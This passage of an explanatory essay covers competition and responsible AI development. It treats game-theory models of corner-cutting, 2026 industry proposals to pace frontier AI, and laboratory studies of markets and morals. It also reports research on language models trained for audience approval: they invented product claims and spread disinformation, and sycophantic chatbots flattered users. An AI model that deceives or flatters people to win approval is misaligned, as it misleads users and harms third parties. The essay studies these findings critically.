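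A charge that applies to only one company may leave that company worse off than no charge at all. If its rival operates from a country without such a law, the rival will cut corners regardless. The regulated company's best response is to take care, which earns it 5 while its rival earns 13. Moral scruples have the same effect if only one company's managers have them. Managers who would pay 4 to avoid selling untested medical software will test it and lose customers to a less scrupulous rival.

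### Five conditions for cooperation

Companies may be able to cooperate without a regulator. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make this more likely: high trust (confidence that others will cooperate), shared upside (a larger gain when everyone does), low exposure (a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone), low advantage (a smaller gain for one that exploits the others), and shared downside (a worse outcome when nobody cooperates).

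If *p* is the probability that the rival will take care, a company should take care when

*p* × (both careful) + (1 − *p*) × (careful alone) > *p* × (careless alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both careless).

With the original numbers, no value of *p* satisfies this condition, so trusting a rival to take care is not enough to make a company do the same. But suppose patients leave a careless company when there is a safer one to switch to, so that a lone careless company earns 9 instead of 13. A company should then take care if it thinks the chance that its rival will take care is above two-thirds. This threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half if a lone careful company earns 6 instead of 5, or if both companies earn 6 instead of 7 when both are careless. It falls from two-thirds to two-fifths if both earn 12 instead of 10 when both take care.

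Real companies also compete repeatedly. Suppose, with the original numbers, that a company gains 3 by cutting corners this year, but its rival retaliates by cutting corners every year after, which costs the first company 3 a year. If the competition has no foreseeable end, cutting corners is profitable only for a company that values next year's money at less than half of this year's. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival can see what happened and the companies expect to compete again. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once.

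"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends that companies correct false beliefs about one another, do some safety research together, open more of their work to outside scrutiny, and support rewards and penalties for meeting high standards. Its examples from other industries suggest that penalties matter a good deal. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally consider more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. The nuclear scheme may work better because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

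The model treats companies as if they cared only about profit. Askell and colleagues don't believe this, but use it as a worst case because other motives will usually favour responsible development. They also warn that treating companies as profit-driven "can be self-fulfilling". In the game, for example, when the threshold is two-thirds, two companies that would each prefer to take care will both cut corners if each puts the other's chance of taking care at one-half. A manager who has learned from economists that every firm maximises profit could easily arrive at that estimate. Ulrich's complaint that economists turn a worst case into an ideal applies here, although expecting selfishness is enough to cause the damage, even if nobody admires it.

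### When competition erodes ethical conduct

Economists disagree about how often competition pushes responsible firms into careless conduct. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), Andrei Shleifer argued that competition explains much of the conduct that people blame on greed. His examples were child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. When some manufacturers cut their costs by employing children, the price of their goods falls, and a competitor who refuses to do the same earns less or closes. The competitor may care about children as much as before, but refusing to employ them has become more expensive.

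Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run. Competition makes societies richer, and he expected richer people to be willing to pay more for ethical conduct. This fits the history of child labour reasonably well, but it is less reassuring for a technology that could do serious harm within a few years.

In *The Morality of Markets* (2024), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole find instead that intense competition does not worsen the behaviour of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences, so long as those suppliers remain profitable. As a simplified example, suppose a company can save 2 per customer by cutting corners, and its owner minds the resulting harm as much as losing 3. She will take care whether she has one rival or ten, because more rivals mean fewer customers and lower prices but don't change either of those amounts.

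A careful supplier's position changes if she can no longer cover her costs. Say she makes a profit of 1.5 per customer while taking care, and careless rivals then push the price down by 2. She loses 0.5 per customer, and must either lower her standards or find someone to pay for them. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that intense competition may reduce the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profit organisations, and that both may need protection.

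The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shleifer's manufacturer has little profit left to give up, while the main result in *The Morality of Markets* concerns suppliers that still have some. For an AI company, the effect of competition depends largely on how far rivals have already driven down its margins. If a firm has a large and loyal customer base, competition does not explain all of its careless decisions.

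### Binding law and its side effects

Strine argues that without legal limits, well-meaning business leaders will be dragged down. This resembles the two-firm game, with stockholders punishing whichever company earns 5. He wants binding rules before harmful products reach the public, and compensation for the people they injure. In his account, the AI industry was using a favourable political moment in 2025 to try to avoid both. He adds that governments can fall into the same trap as companies. When the United States gave up on regulating AI to stay ahead of China, it put pressure on the European Union to weaken its own rules so that European companies would not fall behind.

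Strine's historical examples, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, don't show that every law would have helped. He chose industries that behaved badly, and a fair test would also include industries that behaved tolerably with little regulation.

A common reply is that regulation protects large companies from small ones, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. A company with revenue of $10 billion would hardly notice an annual audit costing $20 million, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million could not pay for it. Data protection law provides some evidence of this effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside technology suppliers that websites used before and after the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. One week after enforcement began, websites used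 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

This is a good argument for exempting small companies or scaling the rules to the danger of the product. It is a weaker argument against having any rules, because without a charge, the game also favours firms willing to be careless. The objection is stronger when the largest companies help write the rules, as some are now trying to do.

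### Attempts to agree on limits in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He feared that AI systems were starting to speed up the development of their successors, and that safety work would not keep up. He also wrote that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

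The evaluators were the only thing Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. In the game, evaluators raise trust because they let rivals learn whether a company is keeping its promises. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support. The obvious worry is competition law, since an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly could look like a cartel.

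Anthropic took the same position in October in its share prospectus, which describes the company's business and risks to potential investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will accept embedded evaluators but will not otherwise slow down on its own, because it thinks any further slowdown must happen across the industry. He also reports that the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

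Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at the time at $131 billion and its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion, though he also counts commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. Anthropic could probably have survived some delay, so bankruptcy is not the best explanation of its position. A company might also refuse to slow down alone because it thinks doing so would achieve nothing. A video platform that retrains its recommender can at least help its own users sleep. But if a developer delays a dangerous system, a rival may release a similar one a few months later, leaving the public no safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had made a similar argument to *TIME*. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

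The argument is sound if the rival really would go ahead, but every developer can make it at the same time, each treating the others as the reckless competitor. It also doesn't account for how much slower the rival would be, and even a few months' delay might be worth having.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how competition can encourage care. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A careless company can therefore lose staff and customers, just as a responsible one can. In the game, this moves earnings from the careless company to the careful one. If the shift is larger than 3, taking care becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. Amodei calls the effect very strong, but he is not a neutral source, and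 he evidently doesn't think it is strong enough, since he asks for legislation in the same essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company raises its rivals' standards but also draws them into a faster race to build powerful systems.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, defend commercial competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power, but call for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and says that it accepted some competitive disadvantage when it paused training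 and evaluation of its most capable models. If so, a leading developer can accept such a disadvantage at least temporarily.

Any such agreement needs a measure that all the companies accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case after the first stage of its training. He also published OpenAI's own figures, a small example of a company cooperating before it knows whether others will reciprocate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

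Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's equivalent figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He doubted that this measure could support a limit by itself, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could game it. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

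Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He examined models whose developers publish the trained parameters, and measured their ability with an index that combines many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did among the best of these models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. On this estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, and companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into improvements it didn't restrict.

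Other critics doubt the companies more than the slowdown itself. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Amodei's talk of slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", since a general slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead. Amodei himself had presented a slowdown as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A rule can benefit the leading companies and still prevent harm, so neither objection shows that a slowdown would be bad for the public. Both are better arguments for having someone other than those companies set the limits.

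In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and the pace of development generally. He wants it to add to existing liability, so that a company that complied could still be sued for carelessness. Such a law comes closer to the charge of 4 than anything the companies could agree among themselves. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

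## Laboratory experiments on markets, morals and models trained to sell

Shleifer argued that competition makes ethical conduct more expensive. A worse possibility is that trading itself makes people care less about the harm they do. That would lower λ, the weight that Hart and Zingales's shareholders give to harm, and make even a company with comfortable profits less willing to give any up. Experimenters can test for this effect by offering people the same moral choice inside and outside a market.

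### Letting a mouse die for ten euros

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered people money to let a mouse die. Participants read that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care" and that the animal was young, healthy and likely to live about two years (instructions quoted in translation by Econlib, 2013). They also watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. The mice at stake were real surplus animals from experiments and were due to die anyway. The researchers bought and housed each one that a participant saved.

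In one condition, 124 people each decided alone, and only once, whether to take €10 or save the mouse, and 46 per cent took the money. In another, a buyer and a seller bargained in each of ten rounds over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 72 per cent were willing to accept €10 or less at least once.

Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) reports that in a larger market with many buyers and sellers, sellers asked for only €5. When the researchers replaced the mouse with credit at a local shop, they found no such effect, so bargaining doesn't simply make people accept low prices for everything. Falk and Szech suggested that traders feel less responsible because someone else is involved, that seeing others trade makes it seem acceptable, or that haggling distracts them from the mouse. All three could easily happen to a product team at a large company.

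Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that people who decided alone had one chance to take the money, while traders had ten. They ran a new experiment with students in Zurich, who chose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation to pay for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Some decided individually and others bargained in pairs, and in each group some did so once and others ten times. The table gives the percentage willing to give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

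| | Decided individually | Bargained in a market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | 69.4 | 74.5 |
| Ten rounds, by each person's median price | 57.1 | 56.6 |

Comparing one individual decision (41.2 percent gave in) with ten rounds of bargaining (74.5 percent) closely reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But people who decided individually ten times gave in nearly as often as the traders, and in a single round the market made no difference.

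Some of the effect of repetition comes from the counting method, which Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir took from Falk and Szech for comparison. It classes people by the lowest price they would accept in any round, so anyone who wavers has ten chances to fall below the threshold. Classing people by their median price largely avoids this problem, but the figure still rises from about 41 to about 57 per cent. The researchers suggest that someone who behaves well in one round may feel entitled to behave worse in another, which psychologists call moral licensing. People may also give in early because they expect to make up for it later. On average, behaviour did not get steadily worse over the ten rounds.

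With about 100 people in each group, the Zurich experiment could easily have missed a market effect of ten percentage points. The researchers conclude only that economists know less about markets and morals than they had thought. If repetition is what matters, video platforms still have a problem. Their engineers may have to choose between watch time and users' sleep every time they test a new version of the recommender, and choosing watch time only some of the time would be enough to cause harm. Engineers at a public broadcaster who tested their recommender as often would face the same temptation.

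### Buyers and sellers who pay to avoid harm

In the mouse experiment, any trade killed the mouse, but real markets often offer a more expensive product that does less damage. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a laboratory market with this option. Firms could produce cheaply and harm a third party, or pay more to reduce the harm, and consumers chose what to buy. In the Swiss part of the study, many firms and consumers kept choosing the responsible product, and consumers paid a premium for it. This behaviour generally persisted when the researchers varied the market conditions.

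The premium, which is the revenue *r* in the test for a single firm, reduces the cost of responsibility but may not remove it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the harmful product costs 10 to make and the responsible one costs 14. If buyers pay 3 more for the responsible product, its maker recovers 3 of the extra 4 and must cover the remaining 1 some other way.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir cite this study as evidence that markets may erode moral values in some settings, even though they found no sign of this in their own experiment. The two findings are compatible because people may care less about harm when trading but still care enough to pay something to avoid it.

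Bartling, Valero and Weber varied consumers' incomes in a similar laboratory market and found that higher incomes increased the share of responsible purchases. This supports Shleifer's hope that people will pay more for ethical conduct as they get richer, although a larger budget in an experiment is a limited substitute for decades of economic growth.

### Forty-five tests of the same question

Since the results seemed to depend on how researchers set up their experiments, Huber, Dreber and colleagues tested many designs at once in *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, received 95 designs, and ran 45 of them. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these 45 designs, about 400 to each.

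In one design, participants solved puzzles, reported their own scores and earned £0.10 for each answer they said was right. Those in the competitive version earned another £0.70 if they reported more right answers than a rival, so they had more reason to lie. In another design, participants positioned sliders on a screen and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In the competitive version, the fastest of 25 players won £10 before deciding how much to donate.

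Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The pooled effect was −0.085 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.147 to −0.022. Researchers usually call even an effect of 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

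The effect varied much more between designs than chance would explain. When Huber and colleagues analysed every design in the same way, the pooled effect was again about −0.09, but the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the true effects again follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A team that ran only one of these experiments could have confidently reported that competition improves behaviour or that it worsens it. Huber and colleagues compared designs by the type of moral behaviour, whether winning earned money, and whether cheating helped people win, but these features explained only about 6 per cent of the variation.

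Even the small average effect is somewhat uncertain. Huber and colleagues found suggestive evidence of harm in the half of the designs that other teams had rated lower for quality, but not in the higher-rated half. The stakes were also tiny, and participants competed online against strangers. An executive whose job depends on beating a rival might behave worse than they did, or better because colleagues are watching.

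One of the teams reported in The Conversation (2023) that, in its own design, losing a number-guessing game made people more dishonest (an effect of −0.34), while the winners did not change. The team found this result while exploring its data, and nobody had replicated it. The result is consistent with Campbell's expectation that firms behave better when they are financially healthy. But Campbell's struggling firm cuts corners because it needs the money, whereas someone who has lost a guessing game may just feel unfairly treated.

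### Models trained to win customers

Companies increasingly use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to write their sales copy. Training can change how a model writes, even though the model has no conscience for a market to erode. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win approval from simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media, then checked whether the models had become less truthful.

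The sales experiment used 1,024 descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon, and each model wrote two sales pitches for every product. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers, each with a different biography. The simulated customers commented on the two pitches and chose one.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the pitch that most customers chose, discarded the other, and trained the model to write more like the one they kept. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments, so that it could learn which parts of a pitch had worked. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products.

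Neither method was meant to reward lying, and El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. But the customers saw the pitches without the product descriptions, so they couldn't tell whether a claim was false. For a watch case, the untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning referred to "high-quality materials", and the one trained with text feedback advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which wasn't in the product description.

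El and Zou then used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to flag harmful text. The table gives their results for text feedback. A trained model no better than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of the time.

| Setting | Model | Wins against untrained version | Type of harm | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
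| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The evidence from sales is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0 per cent rise is 0.32 percentage points, or about three extra misleading pitches in 1,000. It could easily be noise, because El and Zou ran the check for misleading pitches three times and it flagged between 1.76 and 2.54 per cent of those from the untrained Llama model. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly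 any more customers.

In the election experiment, the models wrote campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and disinformation rose by about a quarter for both Qwen and Llama. Populist language, which El and Zou also counted as harmful, rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent of Qwen's messages and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent of Llama's. Some readers will disagree with counting populism as harmful, since a candidate may sincerely believe that an elite has betrayed the public.

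The largest increase came on social media, where the models wrote posts about news articles and Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled. One post, for example, raised a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80. Llama was the clearest exception. It became more popular and more accurate, so training a model to please an audience doesn't always make it less truthful.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent, but election disinformation did not change. Social media disinformation rose by 9 per cent instead of 71. Some of the harm therefore depended on how the researchers described the audience.

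They also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This is very close to the simulated result and suggests the gains in persuasiveness were real. But these people only said which description would make them more likely to buy, without paying for a watch case or finding out that it wasn't silicone.

Real customers can return a product, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and American law prohibits deceptive sales practices. In terms of the test for a single firm, the simulation includes the extra sales from a false claim but leaves out the lost trust and the liability, *l*. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications and so reduce the problem. Such penalties would work better for watch cases than for political messages, since a voter may never learn that a claim was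 false.

Simulated people may also differ from real ones in less obvious ways. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then had GPT-4o play the same people. The simulation ranked the chatbots in much the same order overall as the real participants did, but it predicted individual judgements poorly. The simulated users also raised different topics and resembled one another far more than the real participants did. A company might therefore use such a simulation to identify its most popular chatbot, but not to identify the people a chatbot would harm.

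When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company rejected the job because it blocks training on election content. They found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### Why flattery sells

Training on the preferences of real people can cause problems too. Kirk and colleagues trained two of their four chatbots on people's ratings of earlier chatbot replies. Participants preferred these two, but the training also made them wordier, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

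Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how sycophancy affects people who ask for advice. They first tested 11 leading models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time.

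They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or critical chatbot. After this one conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery.

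These judgements did not differ significantly with the tone of the reply, warm or neutral, or with whether participants thought a human had written it. Labelling advice as AI-generated would therefore probably not help much.

The study has limitations. It compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live conversations, nobody outside the conflict established who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel wronged. The study measured what people intended to do after one session, not whether they later made up with anyone.

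Participants nevertheless liked the flattery. They rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to use it again. A chatbot company earns more from users who come back, whether it sells subscriptions or advertisements, and it may also train its next model on users' ratings. If users rate flattery more highly, the company can end up with a more flattering product even if nobody decided to make one. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

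A 13 per cent higher score on a seven-point scale doesn't mean 13 per cent more visits, so the study doesn't show how much revenue a company would lose by making its chatbot more candid. But it suggests that customers won't force companies to do so. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a company selling a more honest one would have trouble showing them the difference. Much of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers, such as the friend who never gets an apology. Askell and colleagues had identified both problems for AI products in general.

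Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and call for audits of models before release. Their conclusion is strongest for personal advice. A company that uses a chatbot to check its accounts or code has good reason to want one that disagrees when the company is wrong, because the mistakes harm the company itself.

### What people say they would pay for

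Some customers might pay extra for a more responsible product if they could recognise it. König, Wurster and Siewert (2022), in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, tested this with a choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people repeatedly choose between imaginary products that differ in several features, including price. If people are as likely to choose an explainable assistant at $12 as an otherwise identical one at $10, for example, the researchers infer that explainability is worth $2 to them.

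In this study, people were willing to pay for a personal assistant whose workings they could understand, but not for one that used less energy. This makes sense if people mostly pay for ethical features that benefit themselves. An explanation helps the assistant's owner, while the benefit of saving electricity goes almost entirely to others. Participants in Bartling, Weber and Yao's experiment did pay to protect third parties, but each cheap product in that market did definite harm, whereas one person's assistant adds very little to the world's energy use.

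Harvard Business Review's *How responsible AI protects the bottom line* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports research with 3,268 consumers in which responsible features, particularly privacy and auditability, increased adoption by up to 63 per cent. That is the largest gain, so the typical gain must be smaller.

People who choose between imaginary products don't have to pay for them, and they may want to look responsible to the researchers or to themselves. The format also draws attention to ethics. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which people compared two AI systems for medicine, bank loans or education, with their ethical features listed side by side, which shoppers rarely see. The press release for the mouse experiment, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), says that people who object to child labour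 still look for the cheapest electronics and clothes.

Lack of information widens the gap. Klesel and Messer (2026) point out that users can often choose between AI models but can rarely find out how much energy each one uses. Many also think of online services as free. Someone who sincerely wants an efficient model therefore has no practical way to choose one, and a company that builds one gets no reward.

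Researchers have measured what people actually pay for fair-trade coffee and similar goods, but there is little comparable evidence for AI products. Even Kirk and colleagues, whose participants had just used four working chatbots, asked only for hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription. A company that relies on such answers could lose money. Suppose a company whose chatbot has a million subscribers would lose $250,000 a month from cancellations if the chatbot stopped flattering them. In a survey, 30 per cent of subscribers say they would pay $1 a month more for honest advice, which would bring in $300,000 a month. If only a third of them actually pay, the company gets $100,000 and is $150,000 a month worse off.

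## Training experiments with ethically selected data

When Kirk and colleagues trained chatbots on users' ratings, the chatbots became more sycophantic because users rated flattering answers more highly. A developer could instead choose whose behaviour a model learns from or which texts it trains on. Ethically curated machine learning means choosing training data, labels or objectives by ethical criteria as well as by volume and predictive value. Its cost to a company depends on how expensive the data is to sort and which abilities the model loses.

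### Hagendorff's method

Hagendorff proposes that commercial AI systems learn from a subgroup *X*, the people who are "most competent, eligible, or morally versed" for the task. Most of these systems learn from everyone who uses them, an approach he calls *n* = *all*. He compares this with medical imaging, where developers who train software to read X-rays have experts label the images because they want the software to reproduce expert judgement. He asks why developers don't select as carefully elsewhere.

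A developer who follows his method first decides what good behaviour would mean for the product, then lists the available data about how people act. She uses tracking software to infer traits of the people who produced the data, such as their age, education or impulsiveness. Finally, she keeps or gives extra weight to data from people whose traits suit the goal, and discards or discounts the rest.

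For driverless cars, the goal is safety. Some carmakers already record how human drivers steer and brake, and use these actions to label video of the road. Hagendorff lists traits that researchers have linked to crashes, including youth, being male, aggression, low income and poor mental health. The car can also detect signs of risk, such as how closely the driver follows other vehicles, how hard they press the pedals and whether they shout. The developer would discount data from riskier drivers, so the autopilot would learn mainly from calm, experienced people, who "tend to be female".

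For social media, he would pursue truth, information quality and fair public debate instead of engagement. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, emotional thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A platform could detect the fast kind from how quickly people scroll or comment, and train its recommender mainly on behaviour that looks deliberate. It would also favour users with higher education and no extreme political or religious views, who normally read verified sources.

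Hagendorff applies the same proposal to search engines, online shops and chatbots. For chatbots, he suggests favouring edited or peer-reviewed text, the part of his proposal closest to what developers have since tried. He built none of these systems, so the paper can't show whether a self-driving car trained on ethically selected data would crash less, or how many users a feed trained on such data would lose.

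There is also a technical reason to doubt that a self-driving car should learn only from careful drivers. They seldom get into trouble, so the car would have few examples of how to get out of it. Footage of a reckless driver recovering from a skid might be among the most useful training data.

### Whose behaviour should count

The most obvious objection is that selecting data this way ranks people by class or education. In his 2020 preprint, Hagendorff wrote that to describe the practice "in a more politically correct manner", one should speak of ranking behaviour or traits instead of classifying individuals. He dropped the phrase from the published paper, where he says only that he does not propose to rank individuals as such.

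His examples make this hard to accept. If a careful driver's data counts for less because he is 19 and poor, the carmaker has ranked the driver himself. The ranking is also unnecessary, because a carmaker can measure how closely someone follows other cars and how sharply they brake. Once it has those measurements, the person's income adds little, and using it penalises careful people who happen to be poor. A platform can likewise check whether an article is accurate without finding out whether its readers went to university. Inferring traits makes more sense when the work is hard to check, as with a radiologist's label, but then the relevant trait is training in the task.

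Hagendorff answers the charge of discrimination by arguing that some biases are legitimate. His example is a fire service, which needs people who can lift heavy weights and so will tend to hire more men. This supports selecting people by performance, since a fair fire service tests whether applicants can lift and would hire a woman who passed. It does not support selecting them by education, which depends heavily on class. Hagendorff himself notes that social position is largely "hereditary". A feed trained mostly on graduates' behaviour would probably neglect subjects that matter more to other people, such as warehouse pay.

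Another objection is that it would be paternalistic for a small group to decide what is good for millions of users. Hagendorff replies that the aim is to benefit as many people as possible, and that technology already contains values that users never agreed to and its makers often never thought about. The second point is a good one, since a feed that learns from every click gives the most influence to whoever clicks most. But it shows only that somebody has to choose, and leaves open whether a company has the right to.

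He proposes that companies publish their criteria and share the decision with social scientists, ethicists and standards bodies, consulting more widely when more is at stake. This would help, but it wouldn't meet Habermas's standard, which requires agreement among the people affected. Users whose clicks would count for less are among those people, and a panel of experts can't agree on their behalf.

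His method also depends on surveillance. Hagendorff replies that companies already track people and could put the same tools to better use without extending them, though he admits that this may be a weak argument. He adds that companies can anonymise the data, for example through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell much about any one person. He acknowledges that this makes the data less accurate. Anonymising the data also doesn't remove the incentive his method creates. A company that selects data by personality, religion or mental health has a respectable reason to keep inferring all three, and it can use the same profiles to sell advertising.

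Finally, the tracking software may misjudge people. Hagendorff expects such errors to matter only if they occur in "an overwhelming number of cases", because the training data is an aggregate. That is a fair reply if the errors are random, but errors concentrated in one group can matter even when most judgements are right. Suppose two cities each supply data from 1,000 careful drivers, and the software treats raised voices as a sign of aggression. It wrongly rejects 50 drivers in the quiet city and 500 in the noisy one. Only 550 of the 2,000 judgements are wrong, but the noisy city's share of the careful drivers in the training data falls from half to about a third, and the autopilot learns less about that city's streets.

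### Eighty answers on sensitive topics

Developers can avoid most of these problems by selecting texts instead of people. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) made an early attempt at OpenAI, described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society*. They wrote down how the language model GPT-3 should respond on sensitive subjects such as abuse, injustice and political opinion, and prepared 80 sample answers of 40 to 340 words. They then trained versions of GPT-3 a little further on these answers.

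Human raters found that the retrained models kept closer to the stated values than both the original models and control models trained on a similar amount of ordinary, well-written text. The models' general abilities barely changed, and the method worked better on larger models. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, so the cost to a company the size of OpenAI was negligible.

The raters checked the models against positions the researchers had chosen, so the experiment showed that a developer can cheaply give a model a set of values but did not resolve the question of paternalism.

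### Removing dangerous knowledge

Training a model on a few extra examples can change how it answers, but it doesn't erase what the model has already learned. Developers have found it difficult to make a trained model forget dangerous information without damaging its other abilities. So researchers have tried removing dangerous text before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents.

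*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They compared six ways of detecting this information. The most accurate in their initial tests was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what to flag, but it would have cost too much to run on the full dataset. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, was nearly as accurate and could scan all of it.

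The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing would score 25 per cent, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. At the filter setting they chose, the researchers found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless science.

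The score fell by less than three percentage points, and the model knew little about the subject to begin with. Better detection also didn't guarantee a better result. When the researchers had the expensive model double-check what the small one had flagged, the hazardous knowledge score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones they had used to compare the detectors.

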